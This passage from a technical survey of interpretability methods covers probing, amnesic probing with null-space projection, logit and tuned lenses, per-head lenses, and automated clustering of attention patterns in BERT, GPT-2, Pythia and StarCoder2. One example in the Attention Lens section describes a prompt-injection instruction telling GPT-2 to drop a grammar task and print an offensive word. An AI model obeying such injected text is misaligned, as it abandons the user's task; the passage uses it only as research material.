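According to Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the contest between weak and strong probes rests on a confusion. If probing is meant to measure how much information activations contain about a property, the quantity of interest is the mutual information between the property T and the activations R:

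I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's errors can only lead to an overestimate of the remaining uncertainty. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, and there is no reason to weaken it on purpose.

This has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S alone, and processing can never add information about T, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). If every sentence also produces different activations, someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so nothing has been lost either. The two quantities must be equal:

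I(T; R) = I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues state this for BERT's output, but the argument applies to any layer whose activations still differ for every sentence. The accuracy of a perfect probe reading one word's vector would rise once, at the first layer that mixes in the context, and then stay flat. By this account, the curves on the BERT map show how easily a limited probe can extract information about grammar from each layer, not how much of it the layer has.

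Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is worth studying, since later parts of the model could readily use a property that is in an accessible form. They point out that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction, and that counting a probe's layers is too crude a measure. Description length is one attempt to define it.

Their experiments show why the ideal case is far from practice. They trained strong probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT did better in only five languages. In theory it can't do worse, since its activations also identify the word, but the probes had limited training data and could not extract all the information. For dependencies, BERT was ahead in every language, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. Most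 of the information a probe needs for tagging is evidently in the word itself, so tagging is a poor test of what the layers add.

They also object to control tasks. Each word has one fixed random tag, so a lookup table solves the task best, and selectivity favours probes that memorise badly. But memorising words is part of knowing a language. A control task also removes ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in the control task. They read Hewitt and Liang's "Systems" example as a reason to use a better probe rather than a weaker one.

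This objection is sound if the question is how much information is present. It matters less for a map of layers, which is useful only for showing where BERT makes a property accessible.

### When selectivity disagrees with another check

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control tasks don't quite achieve their purpose of isolating what the probe contributes. On GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer that predicts the next token, they compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. In this method, they gave GPT-2 the sentence followed by the marked words and took its prediction for the next token as the label. They trained only a prefix of up to 200 vectors in front of the input.

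A second check on the readers was to reset GPT-2's weights to random values. A reader that still does well on the randomized model must itself have learned much of the task.

| Reader | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

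Prompting ranks last on selectivity but first on the check with random weights, because its 13.1% accuracy there is hardly better than always guessing the most common tag. To find out why the rankings differ, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the reset model. Accuracy fell for all three readers, and prompting dropped from 74.5% to 7.7%. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on how clearly the subject model's activations identify words, as well as on what the reader can memorise. Layers differ in how clearly they identify words, which makes it harder to compare them by selectivity.

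The order of tasks across GPT-2's layers also depended on the method. The probe with hidden layers gave nearly the order known from BERT, with parts of speech first and coreference last, while prompting put semantic roles first and parts of speech last. This difference may not come only from the choice between probing and prompting, because Li and colleagues also located the tasks differently. They used mixing weights for the probe, but for prompting they cut the model down to the attention heads that the task needed most and counted how many remained in each layer.

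### Removing a property from the activations

None of these measures can establish that the subject model uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations, running the rest of the model, and measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word.

To remove a property, they used iterative null-space projection, a method that much the same group introduced as Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It has four steps:

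1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and subtract its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

For a probe with a single direction w, step 2 turns an activation x into

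x′ = x − [(w·x) ÷ (w·w)] × w

For instance, if w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 5), then w·x = 2 and w·w = 1. Subtracting 2w from x gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5), and w·x′ = 0. After the same procedure is applied to every activation, the probe gives the same output for all of them, so it is useless. The altered activations lie in the probe's *null space*, the set of vectors it maps to zero. x′ is the closest point to x in the null space, so the procedure changes the activation as little as possible.

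One round of removal is rarely enough, because several directions can each encode part of the same property. A probe with 12 labels has up to 12 directions, so each round can remove up to 12.

Removing anything from an activation may damage BERT's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. If this did as much damage as removing the property, they concluded there was no evidence that BERT uses the property.

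They started with the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time when that word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Correct words after removing the property | Correct words after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
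| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode with a probe, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance, so a property can clearly be decodable at a layer without being used from that layer on. Removing part-of-speech or entity information did hurt performance. The result for dependencies is hard to interpret, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions leaves little of the activation. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to rule one out.

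They repeated the experiment with the word masked, which is closer to BERT's training. BERT then had to predict the word from its context, and it was right 57% of the time. Accuracy fell to 4.7% both when they removed dependency information and when they removed random directions, so there is no evidence that the last layer's dependency information matters in this setting. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy to 33%, against 55% for the random control. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", so it was no longer predicting the right kind of word.

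### Removal layer by layer

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers as usual, and compared the final predictions with those after random removal.

When the word was visible, probes could read the 12 part-of-speech tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing the tags did the most harm at layer 11, where word accuracy fell by 41 points. When the word was masked, removing the tags did the most harm at layer 3 and its neighbours, and at layer 12. Probes on masked words could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers, so they would not have singled out layer 3.

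Removing entity information at layer 11 lowered the score by 31.09 points when the word was visible. When the word was masked, the largest loss came from removing it at layer 4. Also with the word masked, removing information about where phrases start did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, and removing information about where they end did the most at layer 6.

With visible words, the probes of Tenney and colleagues place part-of-speech tagging earliest, but removal places it near the end. Elazar and colleagues see better agreement for entities, where both methods give more weight to later layers. With masked words, the removal map is closer to the probe map, since parts of speech matter early and phrase boundaries somewhat later. This agreement is loose, because Tenney and colleagues never probed masked words and their order has no counterpart to the second peak at layer 12.

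Elazar and colleagues' own results call for caution about their conclusion that removal shows which layers are responsible for processing a property. After removing part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, they trained new probes on the layers above. With visible words, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so later layers had largely rebuilt the missing information. After removal from higher layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. Removal at layer 11 may do the most harm because only one layer remains to repair the damage, and BERT could have been using parts of speech in earlier layers too.

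The result was different for masked words. When Elazar and colleagues removed the tags at layer 2, probes on all later layers reached only 33–42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. BERT could not rebuild the property, perhaps because the word itself was masked. The early peak for masked words is therefore better evidence that BERT uses the property than the late peak for visible words. Like patching the whole stream, though, removing the property after layer 3 can't show which of the nine later layers uses it.

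### What removal damages and what it leaves behind

Removing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. A word's grammatical role, for instance, is related to its position in the sentence. Random removal doesn't fully control for this, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the information in them. Elazar and colleagues therefore also gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its word prediction. If BERT had lost only the labels, accuracy should recover. At the last layer, with visible words, accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags. For dependencies it reached only 74%, against 94% originally, so the projection had destroyed other information too.

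Control tasks can't fill this gap because a probe trained on random tags finds the directions that identify words. BERT needs those directions to predict words, so deleting them would make its predictions worse whether or not it uses grammar.

When Li and colleagues removed attention heads from GPT-2, most of the damage was general. For each of five properties, they removed the 96 heads, out of 144, that mattered most and measured the rise in GPT-2's prediction error. Removing the heads for entities raised the error by 4.22, while removing 96 random heads raised it by 3.52. Only about a sixth of the damage was therefore specific to entities, and entities showed the largest effect of the five properties.

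Removal can also be incomplete, because null-space projection deletes only what a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues used it on word vectors to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. BERT's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use what remains. A small effect of removal is therefore weak evidence that BERT does not use the property.

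Later work addressed both problems, mainly to hide attributes such as gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a single well-chosen projection can hide gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of null-space projection. The single projection also changed the rest of the space less, judged by which words remained each other's nearest neighbours. For layer maps, using one projection would reduce the damage to unrelated information, which is greatest when a method removes hundreds of directions.

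*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. At each step, the method moves every activation along the network's gradient towards the decision boundary, where the network assigns the classes equal probability. Because the direction differs between activations, the method doesn't remove dimensions the way null-space projection does.

However, stronger removal has a limit, which follows from Pimentel and colleagues' argument. A sentence largely determines its parts of speech, so a perfect probe could recover them from any activations that still identify the sentence. To prevent every possible probe from recovering the parts of speech, a method would have to delete much of the sentence itself, and BERT's predictions would then fail whether or not BERT uses parts of speech.

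## Learned lenses that turn each layer's state into a prediction

A lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. This is also what the subject model outputs, so a lens does not need labels chosen in advance, as a probe for grammar does. Reading the stream after every layer shows how the final prediction takes shape. The simplest lens involves no training, but it works badly on some models, so researchers began to train a small map for each layer.

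### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. The lens takes the model's last step, which turns the final vector into token scores, or logits, and applies it to an earlier vector. With x(n) for the stream after layer n, U for the output matrix and norm for a rescaling of the vector just before it:

model's final scores = U × norm[x(n) + everything that later layers add]

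logit lens at layer n = U × norm[x(n)]

The lens therefore gives the scores that the model would produce if the layers after n added nothing.

On the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the layers after those refined the guess. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess at the rest of the word was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive". The method isn't guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would then show only nonsense. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 probably avoids this because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep one format throughout.

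Other models use a less consistent format across their layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token of the input.

The logit lens also favours some tokens over others, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two predictions p and q are identical and grows as they differ:

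KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log₂[p(token) ÷ q(token)]

If the model gives "Rome" 80% and "Italy" 20% while the lens gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.28 bits. When the predictions of GPT-Neo-2.7B and the lens were each averaged over a whole dataset, the two averages diverged by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model diverged by 0.0068 bits.

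They point to two causes. Later layers may add nearly the same vector on every input, and the logit lens leaves this vector out. The format of the residual stream also changes with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with values so extreme that they account for most of the variation between vectors.

### Training one map per layer

The tuned lens corrects both problems with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector:

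tuned lens at layer n = U × norm[A(n) × x(n) + b(n)]

The vector b(n) stands in for what later layers add on average, and the matrix A(n) translates from the format of layer n into that of the last layer. U stays as it is in the subject model. Training starts from a map that changes nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. It then adjusts A(n) and b(n) to minimise, on average over a body of text,

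KL(model's final prediction ‖ tuned lens prediction at layer n)

The lens learns to predict the model's own output rather than the token that comes next in the text. If the model wrongly completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", training on the model's output rewards the lens for predicting "Sydney", while training on the correct answer would reward it for learning "Canberra", which the model may not have learned. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model had, a known danger with probes.

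At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted linear maps between layers by ordinary regression. Their map from layer n to a later layer m is the matrix A that minimises

sum over examples of ‖A × x(n) − x(m)‖²

This map is fitted to reproduce the later vector itself, while the tuned lens is trained only to reproduce the prediction. Regression needs much less computing power, and m can be any later layer. When m is the last layer, the output matrix turns the result into a prediction, so the map works as a lens.

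### Finding when a prediction forms

Yom Din and colleagues gave the 24-layer BERT the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in …", with the last word masked. The table shows the three highest-scoring words at three depths.

| Layer | Without a map | With the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement | time, it, her |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors | 2009, 2008, 2010 |
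| 24 | september, november, december | september, november, december |

With the map, the top predictions at layer 4 are common words, and nothing suggests a date. By layer 12 the top five are all years, and at the end they are all months. So dates became BERT's top predictions somewhere between layers 4 and 12, and months overtook years somewhere between layers 12 and 24. Without the map, layer 12 would seem to contain nothing relevant. Applying the lens at every layer would narrow each range to a single layer. Belrose and colleagues define the *prediction depth* of a prompt as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing, which here is more than 12.

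The model's final prediction often appears in early layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token from the mapped vectors of early layers matched the model's final choice 28–45% of the time, and was among its final top ten 62–82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the mapped vectors matched the final choice at least 20 percentage points more often than the unmapped vectors did. In BERT, the mapped vectors matched it more than 25% of the time from layer 3 onwards, while the unmapped vectors almost never matched it in the first ten layers. Yom Din and colleagues also checked by hand whether the top five words fitted the grammar of 50 sentences, and found that 85.4% of the words fitted with the map and 52.8% without it.

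Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It consistently predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, which fits the evidence from shuffled layers that the middle layers of a transformer use a common format. Prediction depth also tended to increase with difficulty, as examples that Pythia 12B had learned late in training tended to need more layers. This held on all 11 tasks with reported results, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

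Many early matches are probably words that are easy to predict. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so nearer layer 20. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% at the final layer. About 80% of these early predictions later changed.

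Gupta and colleagues describe this as the model guessing common words first and refining the guess later. But a lens trained to minimise KL divergence does so by predicting frequent tokens when the state contains little information, so the guesses could come from the lens. To test this, they trained lenses with up to 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and it still dominated the predictions from early layers. This is good evidence that early states contain little information about the next token, but weaker evidence that the model makes a guess there, since it never turns an early state directly into a prediction.

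They also checked the timing by patching. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its state at the answer position with the state from a sentiment question, whose possible answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter from A to D after patches at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches at later layers. The layer where this changed closely matched the average layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, so in this case the lens correctly located a change in how the state affects the model's answer.

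### Removing the directions that the lens relies on

A lens could predict the model's output from features that merely correlate with it. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether the model relies on the same directions in the stream as the lens. They call the method *causal basis extraction*:

1. Find the direction whose removal changes the lens's prediction most, as measured by KL divergence. Removal means setting every vector's component along that direction to its average over the dataset.
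2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and repeat to build up a list.
3. Remove each direction in turn from the subject model's stream at the same layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the final prediction moves.

At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was slightly more sensitive overall, since removing any direction changed its prediction by at least 0.002 bits.

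A direction might matter to both the lens and the model but push their predictions towards different tokens. To test this in Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the contents of the ten most influential directions with values from another input and compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

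Some agreement is inevitable, because anything that stays in the stream eventually reaches the output matrix, which the lens also uses. The result still makes it unlikely that the lens at layer 18 depends mainly on features the model ignores. However, removing a direction from the stream does not show which later layer uses it.

### One lens per attention head

A lens on the residual stream reads everything accumulated up to that layer. To isolate what single heads contribute, *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate lens on the output of each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. Each lens converts its head's output directly into scores for all 50,000 or so tokens, and is trained to minimise the KL divergence between these scores and the model's final prediction.

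In one example, they asked the model to correct the grammar of a sentence. The top tokens for head 8 of layer 9 were mostly punctuation and common words. When they added an instruction to ignore that task and print "Nazi", the top tokens included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". The head's output changed with the prompt, but they did not remove that output to test whether the model's answer depended on it.

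These lenses also have much more capacity to learn associations of their own. Each one learns a new output matrix with about 38 million parameters, roughly 65 times as many as a tuned-lens matrix for the same model. Together they have 5.5 billion parameters, compared with about 160 million in GPT-2, and training them took around 14,000 GPU hours. The training goal is also questionable, since each lens learns to predict the whole model's output from a single head. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect that a lens should instead capture how a head's output relates to the input. They left this, and a causal check like that of Belrose and colleagues, to future work. A later write-up, *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), still covered only the one model.

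### Whether the lens runs ahead of the model

A lens can show which next tokens a layer's state favours, but not which operation the layer carried out. In the surgery example, the years at layer 12 could come from a feed-forward block that linked surgery with dates, or from a head that copied information from elsewhere in the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same distinction between what a model is likely to predict and what it is computing.

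A lens can also miss information that the model stores for later use. In another test on GPT-2, nostalgebraist used a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". At the second occurrence, the logit lens showed "plasma" as the prediction only in the very last layers. GPT-2 must have stored the word somewhere to copy it, but in most layers the word was not stored as a prediction at that position.

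The tuned lens, like other trained readers, may also compute things that the model itself computes only in later layers. Its map can learn to turn the direction for "Colosseum" into the direction for "Rome", and the lens would then show "Rome" before the model has retrieved it. Training the lens to match the model's own output encourages this.

The tuned lens can do only a little of this work itself, because it is an affine map applied to one position at a time. It can't gather information from other words or perform the nonlinear steps of a feed-forward block. The lens also does more than imitate the final output. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. In three models, the lens's accuracy peaked at around 0.40–0.45 in an early layer, while the final output was no better than chance. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*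 (2026) used sequences from a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned-lens predictions from middle layers were closer to these probabilities than the model's final output was, although the lens had never been trained on the true probabilities.

These results are hard to explain unless the middle layers contain better predictions than the final one. But they do not rule out shortcuts like the one from "Colosseum" to "Rome", which are simple enough for an affine map to learn. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) found such shortcuts in Anthropic's Claude models. When a prompt required an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip to the output instead of showing the step. The study rates the tuned lens as less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

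The same study proposes a *Jacobian lens*, which replaces the trained map with a calculated one:

J(n) = average effect of a small change in x(n) on the final stream vector, now and at later positions

Jacobian lens at layer n = U × norm[J(n) × x(n)]

The average runs over 1,000 prompts. J(n) measures the effects of changing the state, so it is not optimized to predict the output from correlations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, this lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at later layers. The lens was mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and it covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

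Other recent comparisons suggest that training a map is not always worthwhile. *LatentLens* (2026) applied lenses to the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens on three of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and was only 1.8 percentage points better on the fourth. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens did not significantly change a layer-by-layer comparison of models, though the test used only 100 prompts and one random seed. The case for a tuned lens is strongest on models like GPT-Neo, where the logit lens shows almost nothing until the late layers.

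## A vision model trained on attention patterns

Lenses show which tokens a layer's state favours, but not where in the text that information came from. Attention patterns are more direct evidence of this because they record where each head attends. Researchers usually inspect these patterns by eye or with hand-written rules, which is impractical for a model with over a thousand heads. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision model, the attention pattern masked autoencoder (AP-MAE), to sort them automatically. AP-MAE takes only the patterns as input, whereas Attention Lens takes each head's output.

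### From attention patterns to images

Katzy and colleagues studied three versions of StarCoder2, a code-writing transformer, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. StarCoder2's developers disclosed its training data, so Katzy and colleagues could choose Java files from outside it. They cut each input to 256 tokens, hid 3 to 10 tokens at a random place and had StarCoder2 fill the gap. Each attention head produces a 256 by 256 grid of weights, which AP-MAE treats as a greyscale image. The pixel in row i and column j is the weight that position i puts on position j.

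Training AP-MAE takes four steps:

1. Replace each weight with its natural logarithm.
2. Cut the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and discard those above the diagonal, which are empty because no position can attend to later ones. This leaves 36 squares.
3. Hide half of the squares.
4. Train an encoder to summarise the visible squares and a decoder to fill in the hidden ones from that summary.

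A few tokens receive most of the weight in any head. Without the logarithm, AP-MAE would learn little about the small weights, because mistaking 0.01 for 0.001 is an error of only 0.009, while mistaking 0.9 for 0.09 is an error of 0.81. After taking logarithms, both errors are 2.3. When Katzy and colleagues trained the same model without this step, it filled the hidden squares with corrupted patterns.

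Each size of StarCoder2 has its own AP-MAE. Training used 72 million patterns and less than 100 GPU hours. All the patterns came from completions that StarCoder2 got right, because wrong ones might produce anomalies that disrupt training. Only the encoder is needed after training. It turns any pattern into a list of 512 numbers, and similar patterns should get similar lists.

Attention patterns have the same format in every model, so an AP-MAE trained on one model can also process patterns from another. Katzy and colleagues tested every pairing of training and test models. Reconstruction error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 when both sets of patterns came from the same model. It rose by at most 10% when they crossed the 3B and 7B models, but by roughly 20–40% in any cross-model pairing that included the 15B model. They report that the errors are often within one standard deviation of each other, but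 this is a lenient standard because the standard deviation here reflects how much the error varies from pattern to pattern. They also tested only reconstruction, and only within one family of models.

### Sorting the patterns

Katzy and colleagues then gave StarCoder2 eleven tasks. In nine of them, it had to complete a particular kind of Java code:

- an identifier, such as a variable name
- a true-or-false value, a string or a number
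- a logical, arithmetic or assignment operator
- a closing bracket or the end of a line

The tenth task was to fill a random gap, and the eleventh replaced the code with random tokens. Each task had 10,000 examples. For tasks where a correct answer was possible, half of the examples were completed correctly.

For each head, they compressed the encoder's 512 numbers to 8 and ran a clustering algorithm on about 110,000 patterns. Most heads in the 3B model produced only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7B model produced a wide variety, especially in later layers, while the 15B model had fewer such heads.

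Katzy and colleagues interpreted the clusters by looking at them. One had diagonal bands, which reminded them of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Others had vertical lines, meaning that many positions attend to the same token, and some had squares that they had not seen described before. These descriptions are plausible, but they did not check whether the heads with diagonal bands copy repeated text. AP-MAE also put similar squares of different sizes into different clusters, because it compares whole images rather than the shapes in them.

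The random tokens test whether heads produce the same patterns whatever the input. Only a few recognisable structures remained, and the squares disappeared. Katzy and colleagues suggest that squares may therefore be a strong sign of meaningful computation. The result shows that the squares depend on the input being code. But Java code is repetitive, and a head could produce squares in response to repeated lines without contributing to the answer.

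### Predicting wrong answers

Katzy and colleagues then trained a second model, a classifier made of many small decision trees, to predict whether each StarCoder2 completion was right. Its input is the cluster that each head's pattern fell into, from 720 heads in the 3B model to 1,920 in the 15B model. They trained one classifier per task and left out the random tokens, which have no right answer.

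The classifiers scored between 55% and 60% on identifiers, strings, true-or-false values and random gaps, and just over 70% on line endings in the 15B model. Guessing would score 50%, so attention patterns carry some information about whether an answer is correct, though not much for most tasks. Katzy and colleagues did not compare the classifiers with a simpler predictor, such as the probability StarCoder2 gave its own answer. Line endings may also be an easy case, because the correct answer is always to end the line and a classifier only has to detect whether StarCoder2 is about to do so.

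They next used SHAP values to calculate how much each head contributed to the classifier's predictions. An input's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction from adding that input, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a classifier has two heads as inputs and estimates a 50% chance of a right answer without either of them. Head A alone raises the estimate to 60%, head B alone to 54%, and both together to 70%.

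SHAP value of A = [(60 − 50) + (70 − 54)] ÷ 2 = 13 points

SHAP value of B = [(54 − 50) + (70 − 60)] ÷ 2 = 7 points

The two values add up to the full change of 20 points. A head's value depends on which pattern it produced, so Katzy and colleagues averaged the values for each cluster and took the largest difference between the averages of a head's clusters. Plotting this number by layer and head gives a map for each task. A few heads stood out on each map, and these heads differed between tasks. The maps for line endings were sparser for larger models, which Katzy and colleagues take as a hint that heads are more specialised in those models.

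### Zeroing heads and the 13.6% gain

Katzy and colleagues then tested the maps by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero. They chose heads whose SHAP values were the most positive (associated with right answers), the most negative, or near zero, or they chose heads at random. For each choice they ran 1,000 completions that StarCoder2 had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

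Zeroing a few of the heads with extreme values improved the results. The largest improvement was on line endings in the 15B StarCoder2 model, with a net gain of up to 271 correct answers out of 2,000. This raised accuracy on the test from 50% to about 63.6%, which matches the headline claim that AP-MAE can raise accuracy by 13.6%.

In ordinary use, however, right and wrong answers don't come in equal numbers. If a model is right a fraction *a* of the time,

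change in accuracy = (1 − a) × fraction of wrong answers corrected − a × fraction of right answers lost

Many combinations of corrections and losses would give the net figure of 271. The table compares two of them, using an invented accuracy of 80% for the model.

| Possible result of zeroing | Balanced test | Model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 271 corrected, none lost | +13.6 points | +5.4 points |
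| 371 corrected, 100 lost | +13.6 points | −0.6 points |

So such a model would gain at most 5.4 points, and its accuracy might fall. The figure of 271 is also the best result across several tasks, three models and many choices of heads. For strings, the largest net gain was 112, in the 3B model.

The comparison with random heads is more informative. Zeroing random heads, or heads with SHAP values near zero, gradually lowered StarCoder2's performance. Zeroing enough heads with extreme values made performance collapse, so that every right answer became wrong and no wrong answer became right. As a group, the heads with extreme values therefore matter more to StarCoder2 than random ones. But the collapse came only after zeroing 100 to 400 of the 3B model's 720 heads, depending on the task and the sign of the values, so it is weak evidence for the importance of any single head.

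The sign of a head's SHAP value also does not reliably show whether the head helps StarCoder2 answer correctly. Zeroing a few heads with positive values improved the results, as did zeroing a few with negative values, whereas removing helpful heads should make the results worse. Katzy and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that several groups of heads compete to produce the answer and that removing some of them settles the competition.

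### Why the map doesn't show which heads do the task

A SHAP map shows which heads the classifier relies on, and these may differ from the heads StarCoder2 relies on. Suppose one head's pattern changes whenever a file contains unusual formatting, and StarCoder2 makes more mistakes on such files. This head would help the classifier predict mistakes even if it had no effect on StarCoder2's answer. Another head might carry out an essential step the same way every time. Its pattern would always fall into the same cluster, so it couldn't help the classifier separate right answers from wrong ones, and its SHAP value would be zero.

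Attention weights are weak evidence of importance. A head's output depends on the vectors it reads as well as on the weights. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20. Later layers may not use that output, or may get the same information from another head. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, Singh (2026) also warns against treating visible weights as a causal explanation.

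In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested this on four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" would fit the woman and "dusty" would fit the window. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "window". They measured the effect on a scale where 1 matches GPT-2's preference after "The woman is" and 0 matches its preference after "The window is".

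The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject. Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, too many for Timkey and Linzen to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, which compares the predictions for every possible next word, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations, below their 5% threshold. The evidence is mixed and covers one type of sentence in one small model. GPT-2 may have the same information elsewhere, or the heads may have mattered only earlier in training.

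Attention patterns are sometimes a good guide to what a head does. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) blocked selected heads from reading the positions they normally attend to, and compared this with blocking the same number of similar positions. It found that the heads' effect on the decision did depend on what they read. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used a related measure of where information flows to pick out two types of head. Zeroing one type made the model's predictions worse than zeroing control heads did, while zeroing the other type had no such effect. The researchers could use the patterns to choose which heads to test, but they needed the intervention to tell the two types apart.

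### Learning one gate per head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the subject model's performance instead of its attention patterns. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). It freezes the subject model's weights and trains only the gates, so that the model predicts the correct text as well as possible.

Good predictions alone don't determine every gate. If a head has no effect on the task, its gate can end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

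loss = −[sum of log P(correct text)] − λ × [sum over heads of logit(gate)]

The logit of a gate rises as the gate opens, and they cap it so that the second term stays small. They first train the gates with λ = 0, then continue from the result in two separate runs. A positive λ pushes gates open and gives the values G⁺. A negative λ pushes them shut and gives G⁻. The two values place each head in one of three roles:

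| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for the role | Expected effect of zeroing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | Little change |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.1 scores 0.1 for facilitating, 0.1 for interfering and 0.81 for irrelevant.

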